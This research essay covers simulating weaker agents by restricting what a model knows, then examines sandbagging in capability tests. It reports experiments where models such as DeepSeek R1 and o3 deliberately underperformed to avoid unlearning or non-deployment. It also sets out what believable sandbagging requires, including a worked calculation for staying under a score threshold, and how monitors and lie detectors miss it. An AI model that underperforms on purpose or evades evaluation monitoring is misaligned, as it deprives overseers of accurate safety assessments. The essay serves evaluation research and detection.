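If a model doesn't reliably ignore information when told to, researchers can take the information away instead. Balog and Bakken did this by limiting how much of the text their simulated fifth-graders could remember. Psychologists estimate that adults can hold about four separate items in mind at once, and ten-year-olds no more than that.

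In the simulator, the model first reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. The program then removes the text, and the model, playing a fifth-grader, has to answer the question using only its notes. If a question depends on three facts and the notes contain only two of them, even a very capable model has to guess the third.

In the first of two versions, the model reads the text once and notes four facts before it sees any questions. In the second, it sees a question, searches the text for relevant facts and notes at most two. The table shows how far each model's average score was from real pupils', in percentage points, and how closely the questions that were hard for the model matched those that were hard for the pupils.

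| Model | Gap, role only | Gap, four facts | Gap, two facts per question | Correlation, role only | Correlation, four facts | Correlation, two facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 0.326 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 0.315 | 0.355 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.397 |
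| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.454 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.285 |

When it could read only once, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 3.1 points of the real pupils, almost as close as two halves of the pupils were to each other (2.6 points). No persona prompt in the study came close. The version that searched for facts had much less effect on scores, presumably because two facts chosen to fit a question usually contain the answer. The restriction apparently has much effect only if the model takes its notes before it knows the question.

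The match with real difficulty remained poor. The highest correlation was 0.455, compared with 0.895 between the two halves of the real pupils. Random guessing got 0.409, and only four of the twelve results with limited memory were better than that. No single simulator had both the most realistic scores and the best correlations.

A likely reason is that a capable model selects which facts are forgotten. When it records four facts, any question whose answer isn't among them becomes hard, whether or not a child would have remembered the answer. Balog and Bakken also tried keeping the same number of facts at random instead of those that seemed most important, and the results were about as good overall. This suggests that the improvement comes from the amount of information lost, not from resemblance to a child's memory.

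The method still preserved the order of difficulty better than changing answers at random. With four facts, the Spearman correlation was about 0.30 for both Llama and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, compared with less than 0.1 after random changes. Searching for facts worked best on questions that required pupils to connect facts or judge a text, where it raised Llama's Pearson correlation from 0.279 to 0.556.

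### Giving the model only what the character perceives

Zhang used a similar remedy for characters who knew too much. The program gives the model a character view instead of the full scene. This view keeps everything the character can perceive and replaces the rest with what she could still observe. If Alex hides something and the character can't see what it is, the model receives only "Alex appears to put something away."

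Across the 11 open-weight models, this reduced net use from 60.7 points to zero. The drop is expected because a model can only guess at a fact that isn't in its prompt, and guesses cancel out in Zhang's measure. More informatively, the characters still used what they were allowed to know, and this permitted use rose slightly, by 0.6 points.

Deleting the hidden event also stopped the leakage, but it made the characters too ignorant. They mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

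Prompting the model to do the filtering was less reliable. Adding a rule that the character knows only what she could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, from over 80, and permitted use by 9 points. Having the model first list what the character could perceive worked better, but six of the models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

In another method, the model first rewrote the scene from the character's point of view, which often removed information the character should have had. Across six models, permitted use fell by 28.6 points for speech and 41.2 points for private messages, compared with less than 4 points under the character view. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese, and its permitted use fell from 86% to zero.

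The character view has the advantage that something other than the model determines what the character knows. A video game already keeps the necessary records, but a researcher who wants to simulate a struggling student has no such records and would have to decide fact by fact what the student has learned.

### The skill that remains

Both methods remove information about one text or scene but don't reduce the model's general skill. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulated pupils still use the model's knowledge of language and can rule out implausible answers. With the same four-fact limit, GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points away from the real pupils, while Llama was 3.7 points away. GPT-5.4 may have taken better notes or made better guesses from them, but Mixtral, an older and weaker model, had nearly as large a gap.

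A character who sees Alex put something away might also use other clues to work out what it was. This may be acceptable in a game, since a clever character could do the same, but it is a serious gap in a capability bound, which is meant to limit what the system can work out as well as what someone has told it.

Restricting what a model learns limits it more fundamentally than telling it to play a weaker agent. Hubinger and colleagues discuss removing all AI-written text from the training data so that the model never learns to predict an AI. They doubt that anyone could remove it all and add that a deceptive AI could still influence what humans write. They also consider training only on text from before powerful AI existed, but this would leave out a lot of useful data and make the model less competitive.

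Neither restriction would make the model as limited as one person. Even a model trained only on human writing learns from the work of chemists, programmers and lawyers, and nothing in the training data prevents it from combining their knowledge when it writes as one of them.

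## What does imitated weakness show about deliberate underperformance on tests?

People who test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, worry that a model will do worse than it can, whereas people who rely on a role to limit a model worry that it will do too well. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could end up with too few.

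*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes two early experiments on deliberate underperformance. In one, van der Weij and colleagues told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it missed questions it could otherwise answer. In the other, Meinke and colleagues gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics research, but told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

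A model may need three abilities to sandbag believably. It has to fail on some questions while performing normally on others, and it has to score close to a target. If anyone examines its mistakes, they also have to look like those of a system that really is weaker.

### Failing on some questions only

Zhang's scenes are the best evidence from imitation that models can underperform selectively. Five proprietary models withheld what their character couldn't know and still used the rest. However, the prompts marked what to withhold, and the character could say she hadn't heard. A sandbagging model would have to recognize the dangerous questions by itself and, on a multiple-choice test, choose a wrong option.

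Under van der Weij's prompt, models had to recognize for themselves which questions tested dangerous knowledge. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that these models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. Several current models can therefore probably fail selectively when told to.

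Occasional slips matter less for sandbagging than for a capability bound, because a model can answer a few dangerous questions correctly and still get a low score.

### Reaching a chosen score

Persona prompts control the score poorly. Changing the prompt changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score a lot, while Llama 3.3 70B's score hardly changed when it was asked to score lower. Some models, such as o3-mini, control their scores better when given an explicit quota and all the questions at once.

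A sandbagging model may not need much precision, though. In Meinke's experiment, any score up to 50% would have avoided the consequence. Suppose a model that could answer all 100 questions on a test correctly instead answers each one correctly with a probability of 35%. The standard deviation of its number of correct answers is √(100 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 4.8, so it would score above 50 less than once in a thousand tests. Calibrated underperformance is harder when the target is an exact score, as it was for the simulated pupils.

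### Making believable mistakes

Most of the imitations were worst at making realistic errors. For example, Balog and Bakken's simulated fifth-graders did worse than random guessing at matching which questions real pupils found hard.

When researchers directly asked small models to underperform, the models' mistakes were even less natural. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for scores below chance, which psychologists use to identify people who may be faking an impairment, such as memory loss. On a multiple-choice test that requires an answer to every question, someone who doesn't know the answers will do about as well as chance, so a score far below chance suggests that the person recognizes the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right and has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer.

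The small models favored certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers in this way. When told to sandbag, Llama-3-8B, for example, chose its answers mainly by their position. If the right answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks the third of four options scores about 25%, the same as random guessing. But real students who struggle still get many easy questions right, wherever the answer appears. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so its crude pattern is weak evidence of what the largest current models would do.

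### Why poor imitation doesn't rule out sandbagging

Models that imitate weakness badly may still be able to sandbag well, because examiners don't always compare a model's mistakes with those of a truly weaker system. Balog and Bakken could make this comparison because they had real pupils' answers. An examiner who sees only a total score can't tell realistic mistakes from answers changed at random.

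A sandbagging model also doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular. If a model imitating a ten-year-old misses questions that real ten-year-olds find easy, the imitation is poor, but the wrong answers still lower its test score.

The persona experiments may understate how well models can deliberately underperform. Senthil Kumar's prompt, for example, left o1 free to make mistakes and then correct them. A model that was clearly told to fail, or had its own reason to, wouldn't face that ambiguity.

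Poor imitation would be more useful for detecting deliberate underperformance if examiners had something to compare the mistakes with. They could give the same questions to the developer's earlier models and check whether the new model misses questions that the earlier ones answered reliably. Such misses would be suspicious, although a new model can also lose an ability for ordinary reasons, such as a change in its training.

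### Obeying a request to fail

It would also be a mistake to conclude from these experiments that models want to hide their abilities. Summerfield and his co-authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers were excited by chimpanzees that seemed to combine signs into new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

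Van der Weij's experiment compared a model told to fail with one told to answer correctly. Each did as it was told, so the result could be explained simply by models' tendency to follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do without being told (its propensity). *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, similarly warns that many experiments may show only that a model can scheme when someone deliberately prompts it to.

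The criticism applies even more strongly to persona prompts. A model playing a struggling pupil gains nothing from a low score, so its mistakes aren't evidence of a motive or a plan. Summerfield's group compares models to actors who can play gangsters convincingly without wanting what gangsters want.

A claim about what models tend to do needs a controlled comparison, but one demonstration can show what a model is able to do if the behavior is too complex to be an accident. One failure is also enough to disprove a claim that a model always behaves well. The aims of a model's usual assistant character matter even if the underlying network has none of its own, because most people deal with the model as that character.

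Summerfield and his co-authors accept that capability alone creates some risk, but think it is less serious because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is reassuring if the people giving the instructions want an honest test. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* points out that a model's handlers can shape its scores too. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could tell a model to underperform, and the model would need no motive or plan of its own. So a government that tests other people's models has reason to worry about obedient underperformance, even if no model ever chooses to sandbag for its own reasons.

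### A warning that looked like an instruction

A model may also underperform because it mistakenly thinks someone wants it to. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, investigated this with a version of Meinke's experiment. Models answered simple arithmetic questions after reading a file that said a model scoring above 50% would go through "unlearning," a process meant to remove its ability, instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%.

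In one run, R1 worked out the correct answers to all ten questions, starting with 5 + 3. It then reasoned back and forth about whether it was supposed to avoid doing too well, and concluded that it must get at least five wrong. According to the prompt, the test would determine whether R1 could be deployed, and R1 seems to have treated deployment as its assigned goal.

If R1 was trying to protect itself, it should have kept underperforming as long as a high score had the same consequence. The researchers therefore tried to make clear that the user wasn't asking for a low score, while leaving the consequence in place. In one version, they removed the sentence about deployment and added a note that the passage about the consequence was for developers only. In another, they moved that passage to a list of changes to the file, which indicated that the policy still applied but the user hadn't meant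 the model to see it. With these changes combined, R1's rate fell to 4.2% and o3's to zero.

They also reversed the rule, so that a score below 50% led to unlearning. The model then underperformed in only 5 of 432 runs, which shows that the arithmetic wasn't too hard. But this result doesn't identify the motive, because a model protecting itself and a model trying to please the user would both do well under the reversed rule.

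Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all the sandbagging by both models. One of the researchers has since regretted how that conclusion was worded and described the evidence about o3 as consistent with confusion but far from conclusive. OpenAI doesn't show o3's full reasoning, so the researchers couldn't check their explanation against it as they could with R1. The reworded prompt may also have made the consequence less noticeable, in which case a model underperforming because of the consequence would have done so less often too.

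The experiment is still a good example of the controls that Summerfield's group asked for. *Model Incrimination* applies the same approach to six test environments, on the grounds that worrying behavior can have harmless causes and so isn't enough to show bad intentions.

### When a test measures the character

A low score can also be an unintended result of the examiner's prompt. Milička and colleagues argue that the abilities people attribute to a model belong to the character it is playing. They point out that researchers sometimes report that models are bad at a task, and then someone else gets good results with a better prompt. On this view, it is more accurate to say that the character failed than that the model can't do the task.

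Suppose an examiner starts a test of hacking skills with "You are a junior IT assistant." The model may answer like one, and the examiner may conclude that the model isn't dangerous. That result is just as misleading as if the model had underperformed on purpose, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

A brief role like this usually has a small effect, but Luz de Araujo's group saw large drops from irrelevant details, so an important test is worth repeating without a role.

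Changing the prompt can distinguish between several explanations for a low score. The table shows the results one would expect under each explanation, assuming that it is the only one that applies and that a high score in the original test led to an unwelcome consequence.

| Reason for the low score | Remove the role | Ask clearly for best effort, but keep the consequence | Attach the consequence to low scores instead |
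|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| It is playing a weaker character | Rises | May rise | May rise |
| It thinks the user wants a low score | Stays low | Rises | Rises |
| It wants to avoid the consequence | Stays low | Stays low | Rises |

Real results would be less clear, because several reasons can apply at once and a change to the prompt can have unintended effects. A model that deliberately hid an ability regardless of the consequences would keep scoring low, just like one that lacked the ability, so these changes alone can't prove that a model is performing as well as it can.

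### What developers and evaluators have reported

Developers also look for signs of sandbagging in their pre-release safety tests. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's approach, describes a check of 1,000 transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read and rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals, deliberate mistakes or unusually unhelpful answers. Anthropic had run a similar check on 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, including some from versions that hadn't finished training.

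Of the Mythos transcripts, 403 came from the final model, on tasks unrelated to biology. The other 597 came from a "helpful-only" version working on biological tasks, where refusals are more common. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may score badly on a test of knowledge about viruses, although it isn't hiding anything. Using a version that rarely refuses reduces this problem, but it also means the check on biological tasks didn't cover the model people would use.

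Ratings like these can be misleading because a judge model may rate wrong answers as dishonest. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) found that a model monitoring another tended to rate incorrect answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. An honest model that was bad at a task would therefore look more suspicious than an honest model that was good at it.

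They also tested an automatic lie detector trained on examples of honest and deceptive text. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. It could also separate one model's honest answers from another's, so its high score in the first test had little to do with deception. The same-model test is more relevant to an examiner, who usually needs to know whether one particular model is being honest.

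OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related behavior called oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Failing a test on purpose to avoid a restriction would fit this definition, but so would exploiting a grading flaw to get an undeserved high score.

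The card reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when pushed to evade monitoring, and *Option-Order Randomisation* cites a 2025 study in which detection based on accuracy also failed. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are mainly evidence of what it can do. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is better evidence of what Astra tends to do, but it covers coding work, where a model may have no reason to hide its ability. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
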